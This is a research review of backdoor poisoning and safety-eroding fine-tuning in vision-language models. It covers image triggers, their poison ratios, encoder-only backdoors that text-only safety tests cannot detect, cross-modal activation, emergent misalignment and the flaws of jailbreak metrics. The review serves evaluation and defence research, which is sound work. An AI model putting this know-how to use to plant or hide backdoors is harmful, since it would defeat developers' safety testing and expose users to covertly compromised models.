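
### What the opening words can and cannot measure

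The researchers scored answers only by their stock openings, which the original models had never learned to use for this purpose. If the scorer checked for a compliant opening, it could miss an original model's compliance in other words, and if it checked for a refusal, it could count a vague answer as compliance. The drop from 35.6% to 0.0% is therefore less reliable than the difference between the poisoned model's answers with and without the trigger.

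Scoring answers by whether they contain refusal phrases can greatly overstate a jailbreak's success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight jailbreak methods on three language models. One method translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It succeeded 96.0% of the time when any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% of the time when a language model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. They read 50 of the final answers from Vicuna and found that 31 had merely translated the request back into English.

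Their test for certain words was looser than a test for a fixed opening phrase, but its results weren't always misleading. For plain requests to Vicuna, the two methods gave 30% and 24%.

The BackdoorVLM results leave little doubt that the image controlled how the answer began. For LLaVA-1.5, harmful text probably usually followed, because the original model had written the training answers when given that same opening. The evidence is weaker for Qwen2.5-VL, which had to continue in another model's style. A judge that read the whole answer would settle whether harmful text followed in both models.

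### Patches, overlays and words

A whole photograph was the most reliable image trigger in the benchmark. The researchers also tried a small patch of visual noise at varying positions and a faint cartoon character overlaid on the picture. The table gives attack success rates at a poison ratio of about 1%.

| Trigger | LLaVA-1.5, with trigger | Qwen2.5-VL, with trigger | Qwen2.5-VL, without trigger |
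|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 7.5% |
| Whole photograph | 99.7% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Faint overlay | 95.4% | 69.0% | 5.6% |
| Small patch | 32.3% | 37.2% | 15.4% |
| Words in the request | near 100% | near 100% | near 0% |

The patch barely worked. When images contained the patch, the poisoned LLaVA-1.5 complied less often than the unpoisoned original. The poisoned Qwen2.5-VL complied more often with the patch than without it, but even without the patch it complied about twice as often as the original model.

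So poisoning does not always make a model look safer. A model that fails to notice the patch sees the same request answered sometimes with compliance and sometimes with refusal. If the two are equally common and p is the probability of complying, the average loss is

−½ log p − ½ log(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = ½. Training then pushes the model toward complying some of the time whether or not the trigger is there. A poorly learned backdoor leaks into ordinary use, where a safety test can find it, while a well-learned one stays out of sight.

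BackdoorVLM suggests that whole photographs and overlays work better because they change a large area of the image, which makes the association easier to learn. Area can't be the full explanation, because faint stripes across the entire picture succeeded only 34.6% of the time on Qwen2.5-VL, a result the paper attributes to the model's robustness to that kind of pattern. Repetition may matter as much as area. The whole photograph was identical in every poisoned example, whereas the patch appeared in different places on different pictures, so the model had to learn to pick it out.

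Raising the poisoning ratio to about 5%, or roughly 1,000 poisoned examples, increased the patch's success rate on LLaVA-1.5 from 32.3% to 99.7%. The researchers describe all the image triggers as consistently successful at this ratio, but the stripes reached only 66.1% in the jailbreak test, and the model complied 16.3% of the time without them. At a 1% ratio, more passes over the data also made the patch more effective, though too many harmed the model's ordinary performance.

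The proportion and number of poisoned examples rose together in this comparison, so it cannot show which mattered. The researchers did not test less than 1% poison with the whole photograph. The attack used one image, but that image appeared in 200 examples. With LLaVA-1.5's batch size of 128, about 70% of the training steps would have included at least one of them. Souly and colleagues' text results suggest that a few dozen examples might have been enough, but nobody has shown this for a photograph. The benchmark does not support the claim that a single poisoned pair is enough.

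### Why words crowd out images

Some attacks combined a word and a patch and were meant to work only when both were present, but the patch had no effect in practice. After training on the simplest such combination, LLaVA-1.5 complied 99.9% of the time when given both parts, 99.9% when given only the word and 0.0% when given only the patch. BackdoorVLM concludes that vision-language models are much more sensitive to instructions in text than to visual features.

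The training loss suggests a simpler reason. Once the model can predict the harmful completion from the word alone, the gradient is close to zero, so the model learns almost nothing more from the patch.

A further experiment supports this reading. The researchers added examples that contained only the word or only the patch and kept the normal responses, to penalize relying on the word. With a patch optimized to be easy for the encoder to recognize, LLaVA-1.5 then complied 99.3% of the time when both the word and the patch were present and 0.1% of the time when only the word was. With plain visual noise as the patch, it complied 24.0% of the time with both present and 19.7% with the word alone. The model could learn to depend on an image when the data penalized relying on the word, provided the image signal was strong enough.

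Image generators show a similar imbalance. *When One Modality Rules Them All* (2026) reports that backdoors planted in diffusion models with both text and image triggers respond almost entirely to the text, and that adding the image trigger brings no gain. However, a dataset poisoned only through its images contains no suspicious word for the model to rely on instead. The strong results for whole photographs show that images can work well as triggers.

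### Training the vision encoder alone

Refusals are a behavior of the language backbone, so a model might keep them if the backbone is unchanged. BackdoorVLM tested this on LLaVA-1.5 by training different parts of the model with the patch trigger and 5% poisoned data. The original model scored 76.7 on VQAv2.

| Weights trained | Success with trigger | Success without trigger | VQAv2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
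| Vision encoder only | 97.1% | 0.6% | 75.8 |
| Backbone only | 97.1% | 0.4% | 75.3 |
| Backbone and projector | 97.1% | 0.4% | 75.4 |
| Whole model | 99.7% | 0.0% | 74.5 |
| Backbone and projector, LoRA | 99.6% | 0.1% | 74.5 |
| Whole model, LoRA | 100.0% | 0.0% | 72.4 |

Training the encoder alone worked as well as training the backbone. The encoder presumably learned to turn the patch into features that push the unchanged backbone toward compliance, much as an attacker adjusts the pixels of an adversarial image to get the same effect. Compliance without the trigger fell to 0.6%, so the encoder also learned to turn ordinary pictures into features that push the backbone toward refusal. The backbone could evidently already refuse these requests, and the image features determined whether it did.

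LoRA made little difference here. This is some evidence that *ImgTrojan*'s results didn't depend on LoRA, but the datasets here contained far more poison. Differences of two or three points mean little, because another experiment in the benchmark with apparently the same patch, ratio and trained weights gave 99.7%, while this one gave 97.1%.

A text-only safety test could never find a backdoor in the image encoder, because a request without an image doesn't pass through the encoder and the poisoned model would answer exactly as the original does. Restoring only the projector's weights would also leave the backdoor in place. BackdoorVLM does not test ways to remove its backdoors, and it lists the lack of work on detection and removal among its limitations. It is therefore unknown whether clean fine-tuning would undo compliance learned from harmful completions, or would first weaken the matched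 refusals that make the model look safe.

### Reaching a backdoor through another kind of input

A backdoor may still work after its original trigger is blocked. In October 2026, Wang, Yang and colleagues reported in *Under the Skin* that an image could activate a backdoor planted entirely through text, with no further change to the model. They tested more than a dozen vision-language models and four planted behaviors, including unsafe compliance.

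The backbone processes projected image features much as it processes words, so an image whose features resemble those of the trigger word can partly reproduce the word's effect, even if the model never saw a poisoned image in training.

The effect on unsafe compliance varied widely between models. In the version with a single-word trigger, the specially made image raised the attack's success rate on Gemma 3 4B to 79.8%, from 10.1% with a plain black picture. The rate rose only from 11.1% to 20.2% on LLaVA-1.6 7B, and from 3.0% to 4.0% on Llama 3.2, which passes image information to its language model through separate attention layers. *Under the Skin* suggests this separation as a possible defense, though the evidence is preliminary.

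The plain black picture alone raised a backdoored Qwen2-VL 7B's compliance with harmful requests from 5.1%, measured with neither an image nor the trigger word, to 45.5%. The model had been fine-tuned only on text, so this resembles the earlier finding that refusals learned from text carry over poorly to requests with images. Any test of cross-modal activation therefore needs a baseline with an ordinary image, and *Under the Skin* includes one.

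Earlier in the year, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models*, found a similar effect in models that accept several kinds of input besides text. They used one kind of input to poison only the small network that joins the encoder to the language model, and could then activate the backdoor through another kind. Their backdoor produced a fixed output and did not target refusals.

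Both attacks require detailed knowledge of the model. *Under the Skin* assumes the attacker has the model's weights and already knows the original trigger, which is more than the attacker in *ImgTrojan* needs. The October experiments tested transfer only from text to images, so they don't show whether words could set off a backdoor planted with a photograph.

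## 2026: poisoned and harmless fine-tuning compared

In *BackdoorVLM*, a trigger image and matched refusals limited harmful compliance to one photograph. Without either, training on harmful answers can do wider damage. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) trained a small vision-language model on racist answers to questions about faces, and the model then gave objectionable answers to questions about unrelated pictures.

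When training on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly on unrelated prompts, researchers call it emergent misalignment. They first observed it in a text model trained to write insecure code. It overlaps with the loss of refusals but is a different failure, so the results are harder to compare with those of the backdoor experiments.

### Training on racist answers about faces

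Gulati and Raval built a dataset of about 1,800 image–text pairs. Each pair combines a photograph from a public collection of faces with a question that invites a stereotype and an answer that supplies one. Other AI models wrote the questions and answers. The data contains no trigger. Gulati and Raval used 1,500 of the pairs to fine-tune Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, in one pass with LoRA.

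They then asked the model 400 ordinary questions, 250 about everyday photographs and 150 in text alone. Another model gave each answer a misalignment score from 0 to 100. Its instructions cover dangerous advice, prejudice, deception, overconfidence and much else. Since the questions were harmless, the scores do not show whether the tested model would still refuse a harmful request.

Training at a LoRA rank of 128 raised the average score on the image questions from 1.37 to 70.71. The rank is the width of the added matrices, so a higher rank means more trainable parameters. The same model scored 41.19 on the text questions. The model trained at rank 8, the lowest tested, scored 39.12 with images and 1.19 with text, so a developer who tested it only on text would have found almost nothing wrong.

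These are worst-case scores. For each question, Gulati and Raval sampled three answers and kept only the worst. If a model gives a bad answer with probability p, the chance of at least one in three is

1 − (1 − p)³,

which is 66% when p is 30%. Averaging the three answers instead lowers the rank-128 image score from 70.71 to 55.23. The pattern across ranks stays the same.

Gulati and Raval conclude that text-only tests can badly underestimate the damage. This is plausible and agrees with what Liu and colleagues found when they removed the photographs from requests to LLaVA-1.5. But Gulati and Raval used different questions for their text-only and image tests, and the judge had extra reasons to mark down an answer about a picture, such as misdescribing it. One fine-tuned model described a skydiving scene that was not in the photograph and scored 95.

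Every training example also included a photograph. The model may have learned to misbehave mainly when it receives an image, in which case any image would act somewhat like a trigger. Asking the same questions with and without an image would help distinguish between these explanations.

### The doubtful 10% figure

Gulati and Raval also mixed harmful and benign examples in different proportions. They report that 10% harmful data raised the score to 39.12 ± 1.51, exactly the same score and margin they give for the rank-8 model trained on 100% harmful data.

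The two figures should describe different models. The mixture experiment reaches 70.71 at 100% harmful data, which is the rank-128 result, so its 10% model presumably had rank 128 too. If the margins are independent standard errors, two models with the same true score would match to two decimal places only about 1 time in 500. The margins also match, which makes a coincidence even less likely.

The most likely explanation is a copying error, but the paper does not show which figure is wrong. In the appendix, Gulati and Raval rescore the models of different ranks but not the mixtures. The later version keeps both figures, and the abstract on the ICLR website still states that 10% harmful data causes substantial damage. That claim has no reliable number to support it until they publish the scores behind the chart.

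Even if the figure is right, 10% of 1,500 examples is 150, several times as many poisoned examples as Souly and colleagues used to create a working text backdoor. The experiment also lacks a control model trained on safe answers to the same questions, so some of the rise could come from fine-tuning itself. This control would have been easy to add because the dataset includes a safe answer for each question.

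### Partial repair

Gulati and Raval tried two repairs on the rank-128 model. In the first, they trained it further on about 2,000 safe examples from an unrelated topic, because they assumed a developer would not know the topic of the harmful data. This lowered the image score from 70.71 to 40.79, undoing 43% of the rise.

The second, activation steering, leaves the weights alone and changes the model's internal states while it answers. Gulati and Raval averaged the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' states over a set of prompts, then subtracted a multiple of it:

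c = average of (h_tuned − h_original), and h_steered = h_tuned − α · c.

The best setting brought the score down to 50.36. Steering was also sensitive to its settings. At one layer, raising α from 1.1 to 1.7 improved the score by five points, while at another the same change raised it from 55.32 to 69.09, probably because the answers became less coherent. The method requires the original model, and a developer who still has that model could retrain it without the harmful data.

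Neither repair used examples of refusals, so it is unknown whether a safety dataset like VLGuard, which restored refusals in LLaVA-1.5, would do better on this model.

### Harmless examples that weaken refusals

Fine-tuning on a dataset with no harmful answers can still make a model less safe. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, searched two ordinary instruction datasets for the examples likely to change a model most. They fine-tuned Llama 2 chat 7B on 100 of them and had GPT-4 score the model's answers to 330 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5.

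| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| Whole dataset | 1.38 | 1.61 |
| 100 selected examples | 3.47 | 3.71 |

The original model scored 1.18, and a model trained on openly harmful examples scored 3.55. So 100 well-chosen harmless examples did about as much damage as harmful ones. An ordinary dataset can have a small average effect and still contain a few examples with a large effect.

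The damage also persisted in more realistic settings. When the selected examples made up 1% of a dataset of about 2,000, the model was still clearly more harmful than one trained on random examples, especially with small batches. Much of the harm remained after later training on 2,000 ordinary examples. The harm faded faster when those examples came from a different field, medicine, and the learning rate was high.

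Moderation tools flagged few of the selected examples. Mixing in safety examples worked better, and as few as five lowered the harmfulness score. Adding more lowered it further when they contained explicit refusals, but not reliably when they were neutral answers.

*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of how harmless data can weaken a model's safety behavior. A safety-trained model sometimes refuses a harmless request because it sounds dangerous. Training on a normal answer to that request pushes the model from refusing to answering, as training on a harmful completion does. The change may stay limited to such requests or spread to harmful ones.

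They tested this by rewording 1,000 harmless requests so that the model was more likely to refuse them, while keeping the original harmless answers. Llama Guard flagged none of these examples. After training on them, Llama 3.1 8B had a harmfulness score of 2.82 on AdvBench, compared with 1.13 after training on the original requests and 4.64 after training on openly harmful data. The model's refusal rate on ordinary requests barely changed, so a general collapse does not explain why it stopped refusing.

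Training did more damage when the original model had refused more of the requests. A smaller experiment used four versions of the same 100 requests, with the same answers in each version. The original model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the requests in the four versions, and training on them gave harmfulness scores of 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, respectively.

However, initial refusals alone were not enough. Two other datasets made the model refuse at similar rates, 91% and 94%, but the first led to an attack success rate of 69% and the second to 5%. In the second, the alarming words always appeared in the same place, so the model could learn to ignore them there and keep its other refusals.

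A trigger image may limit the damage in a similar way. When the training requests with harmful answers are exactly those that include a particular photograph, the model can fit the data by complying only when it sees that photograph. Without the photograph in the training data, the easiest way to fit the same answers may be to refuse less in general. Wang and colleagues did not test triggers or images, so this is a conjecture.

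The paper's explanation is also incomplete. To check that the direction of the change matters, the researchers paired the same reworded requests with refusals. The model then refused every harmful request, but also every harmless one, or 66.5% of harmless ones when the refusals were more varied. Because the model refused so many harmless requests, we cannot tell from this test whether it kept its original judgment about which requests are harmful.

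This attack needed much more data than the triggered text attacks. With 500 reworded requests in a dataset of 1,000, the attack success rate was 15% in the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. With 1,000 reworded requests in a dataset of 2,000, it was 81% or 86%, depending on the type of ordinary data added. Reworded requests made up half of the dataset both times, so their number seems to matter here too, though the type of ordinary data may have differed between the experiments.

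Neither group tested a vision-language model. The mechanism could easily apply to one, because safety tuning often makes such models refuse harmless requests that include pictures. Ordinary visual training would then reward them for answering the requests they had learned to refuse.

### What a misalignment score leaves out

A model that insults people in answer to harmless questions may still refuse to help with a crime. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 14B on risky financial advice, which made it give harmful answers to unrelated harmless questions. They found no strong sign of misalignment on StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests. The 70.71 on the faces test is therefore weak evidence of how often Gemma would comply with a harmful request.

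Some of what looks like broad misalignment may be overfitting. Hao and Andrews (2026), in *We Need a Better Way to Evaluate Emergent Misalignment*, distinguish three cases: a model learns the narrow task, it overfits and repeats what it learned in the wrong places, or its general character shifts. They count only the last as emergent misalignment. A model trained to make nasty remarks about photographs of people might overfit by making them about photographs of anything. The rank-8 Gemma misbehaved with pictures but hardly at all without them, which looks more like overfitting than a change of character.

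Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a benchmark to separate such effects. They fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen harmful datasets and measured eight behaviors, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, on topics outside the training data. If r is the rate of a behavior before training and r′ the rate after it, the score is

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

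the share of the possible increase that actually occurred. A rise from 50% to 75% gives 0.5, as does a rise from 0% to 50%.

The usual test in this field produces a single rate from answers to eight general questions. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviors. Training on insecure code left the models' average rate on the usual test at zero but raised their average discrimination by 0.18.

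Gemma 3 4B, one of the eight models, had an average score of 0.217. Deception shifted the most, by 0.583, while dangerous content shifted by 0.105 and the other six behaviors by 0.005 to 0.271. The model also lost 5.85 percentage points on tests of ability, and the share of its answers that were coherent fell by 16.7 points, but its refusal rate rose by 3.8 points. These tests used only text, and the learning rate was a twentieth of the one Gulati and Raval used, so the figures cannot be used to correct theirs. They do show that this model can become more misaligned and less capable without refusing less.

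For twelve of the thirteen datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained models on the same prompts with harmless answers. Those models hardly changed, which is good evidence that the harmful answers caused the shifts. The faces experiment needs the same control.

Repairs can also be misleading, because one that seems to change a model's values may only change its style. Rao and colleagues at first found that 40 examples of safe advice removed the misalignment from their model, and that a second round of risky advice barely affected it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once they made the lengths similar, the second round brought the misalignment back.

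### Four kinds of training data compared

The table sets these results beside those from earlier years. "Text" marks evidence that comes only from language models.

| Training data | Amount needed | Are all inputs affected? | Do standard safety tests show it? | Does removing harmful samples help? | Does safety tuning repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered poison | Under 10 planted captions with one prompt; 200 harmful answers with images, fewer untested; dozens in text | No, if the model learns the trigger well | No, unless they include the trigger | Untested with images; a few missed samples may be enough | Untested with images; mixed results in text |
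| Untriggered harmful data | 10 to 100 examples in text; 1,500 in the faces test, with the 10% result in doubt | Broadly; more with images than text in the faces test | Yes for answers to harmful requests (text); untested for the faces data | Probably; size of the benefit untested | Partly in text; untested for the faces data |
| Selected benign data | 100 alone or about 20 in 2,000 (text); untested with images | Harmful requests in general (text) | Yes (text) | No, filters find little to remove (text) | Partly, when mixed into the data (text); untested with images |
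| Ordinary benign tuning | No clear minimum; depends heavily on settings | Harmful requests in general, especially with images | Yes, especially tests with images | Sometimes a little | Largely, but the model may refuse more harmless requests |

The last row has the most evidence from vision-language models, but the damage is still hard to predict. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* describes the effect of benign tuning on text models as unpredictable. The repairs by Zong and colleagues required few resources and worked on the requests they covered. But Chen and colleagues warn that this kind of repair tuning can teach a model to link refusals to superficial patterns in wording, so a good score after repair may not hold when the wording changes.

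Triggered poison is the most worrying case for a company choosing which model to release, because it can improve a safety score, as it did in *BackdoorVLM*. Ordinary tuning affects far more models, though. The most useful missing experiment is probably repairing triggered poison with images, since developers already have the safety data to try it.

### Why the published rates cannot be ranked

The headline figures are not directly comparable because they measure different things. The 99.7% for a trigger photograph comes from checking an answer's opening words, and the 94% for reworded harmless requests comes from checking that an answer contains no refusal phrase. The 70.71 for the faces data is not a percentage of answers.

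The 94% shows how much depends on the rule. It comes from the same Llama 3.1 8B model that scored 2.82 on the five-point scale. If s is the share of answers that scored 5, the average is lowest when all the others scored 1, so

5s + 1 · (1 − s) ≤ 2.82, which means s ≤ 45.5%.

In their 2023 experiments, Qi and colleagues counted an answer as a successful attack only if it scored 5. Under that rule, the same answers from the same model would have given an attack success rate of at most 45.5%.

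The requests also differ. Tao and colleagues kept only requests that some attack had already got a model to answer, while AdvBench includes many that a well-trained model refuses easily. The starting models differ in how readily they refuse, and few of the papers report results for the same training without the harmful data. A rate of 60% could therefore mean a large effect on a model that had refused nearly every request, or a modest one on a model that already answered 40% of them.

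### A matched experiment

A fair comparison would start from one recent vision-language model that has already had safety training. Experimenters would fine-tune copies of it on datasets of the same size, with the same settings and number of steps. The control copy would get only ordinary image–text examples, so it would also test the effect of ordinary benign tuning. For each of the other copies, experimenters would replace a fixed number of those examples with either triggered poison, untriggered harmful data or selected benign data.

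The triggered and untriggered datasets should contain the same harmful requests and answers and differ only in their images. Any matched refusals would have to go into every dataset, including the control's. Otherwise they would act as extra safety training for one model, as they did in *BackdoorVLM*.

Every model would then receive the same few hundred harmful requests in four forms: text alone, with a blank image, with an ordinary photograph, and with the trigger photograph. One judge would read each whole answer without knowing which model wrote it, and people would check a sample. With 300 requests, a rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 6 points either way. The tests should also include harmless requests that sound dangerous, ordinary questions, and a measure of ability, to distinguish overrefusal, broad misalignment, and incompetence.

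Let A(m, x) be the attack success rate of model m with image x. Call the original model O, the clean-tuned control C and the poisoned model P, and let u be an ordinary photograph and t the trigger. Three differences then separate the effects:

- ordinary tuning: A(C, u) − A(O, u)
- general damage from the poison: A(P, u) − A(C, u)
- the trigger: [A(P, t) − A(P, u)] − [A(C, t) − A(C, u)]

Suppose the original model complies with 8% of requests that come with an ordinary photograph, the control with 20% and the poisoned model with 25%. With the trigger photograph, the control complies with 22% and the poisoned model with 90%. Of the 82-point rise from 8% to 90%, ordinary tuning then accounts for 12 points, general damage from the poison for 5, the photograph itself for 2 and the poisoned model's learned response to the trigger for 63. A paper that reported only the total rise would wrongly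 attribute the 14 points from ordinary tuning and the photograph to the poison.

To separate the effect of the number of altered examples from the effect of their share of the dataset, the experimenters could use 10, 50 and 250 altered examples in datasets of 5,000 and 50,000. Five training runs of each, with different random seeds and trigger photographs, would show how much the results vary by chance. This would produce 90 altered models and 10 controls. They could then give all 100 models the same safety tuning and repeat the tests. For the filtering column, they would run one content filter over each dataset, replace the removed examples with ordinary ones and train again.

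A hundred training runs is a lot for a small group, but Domingues and colleagues trained 104 fine-tuned models for their benchmark, plus the controls. A much smaller first version could put fifty harmful answers in a dataset of 5,000, with and without a trigger photograph, and add a control. With five seeds for each of the three conditions, it would take 15 runs. It would show how much of the damage a trigger confines to inputs that include it, which no experiment with images has yet measured.
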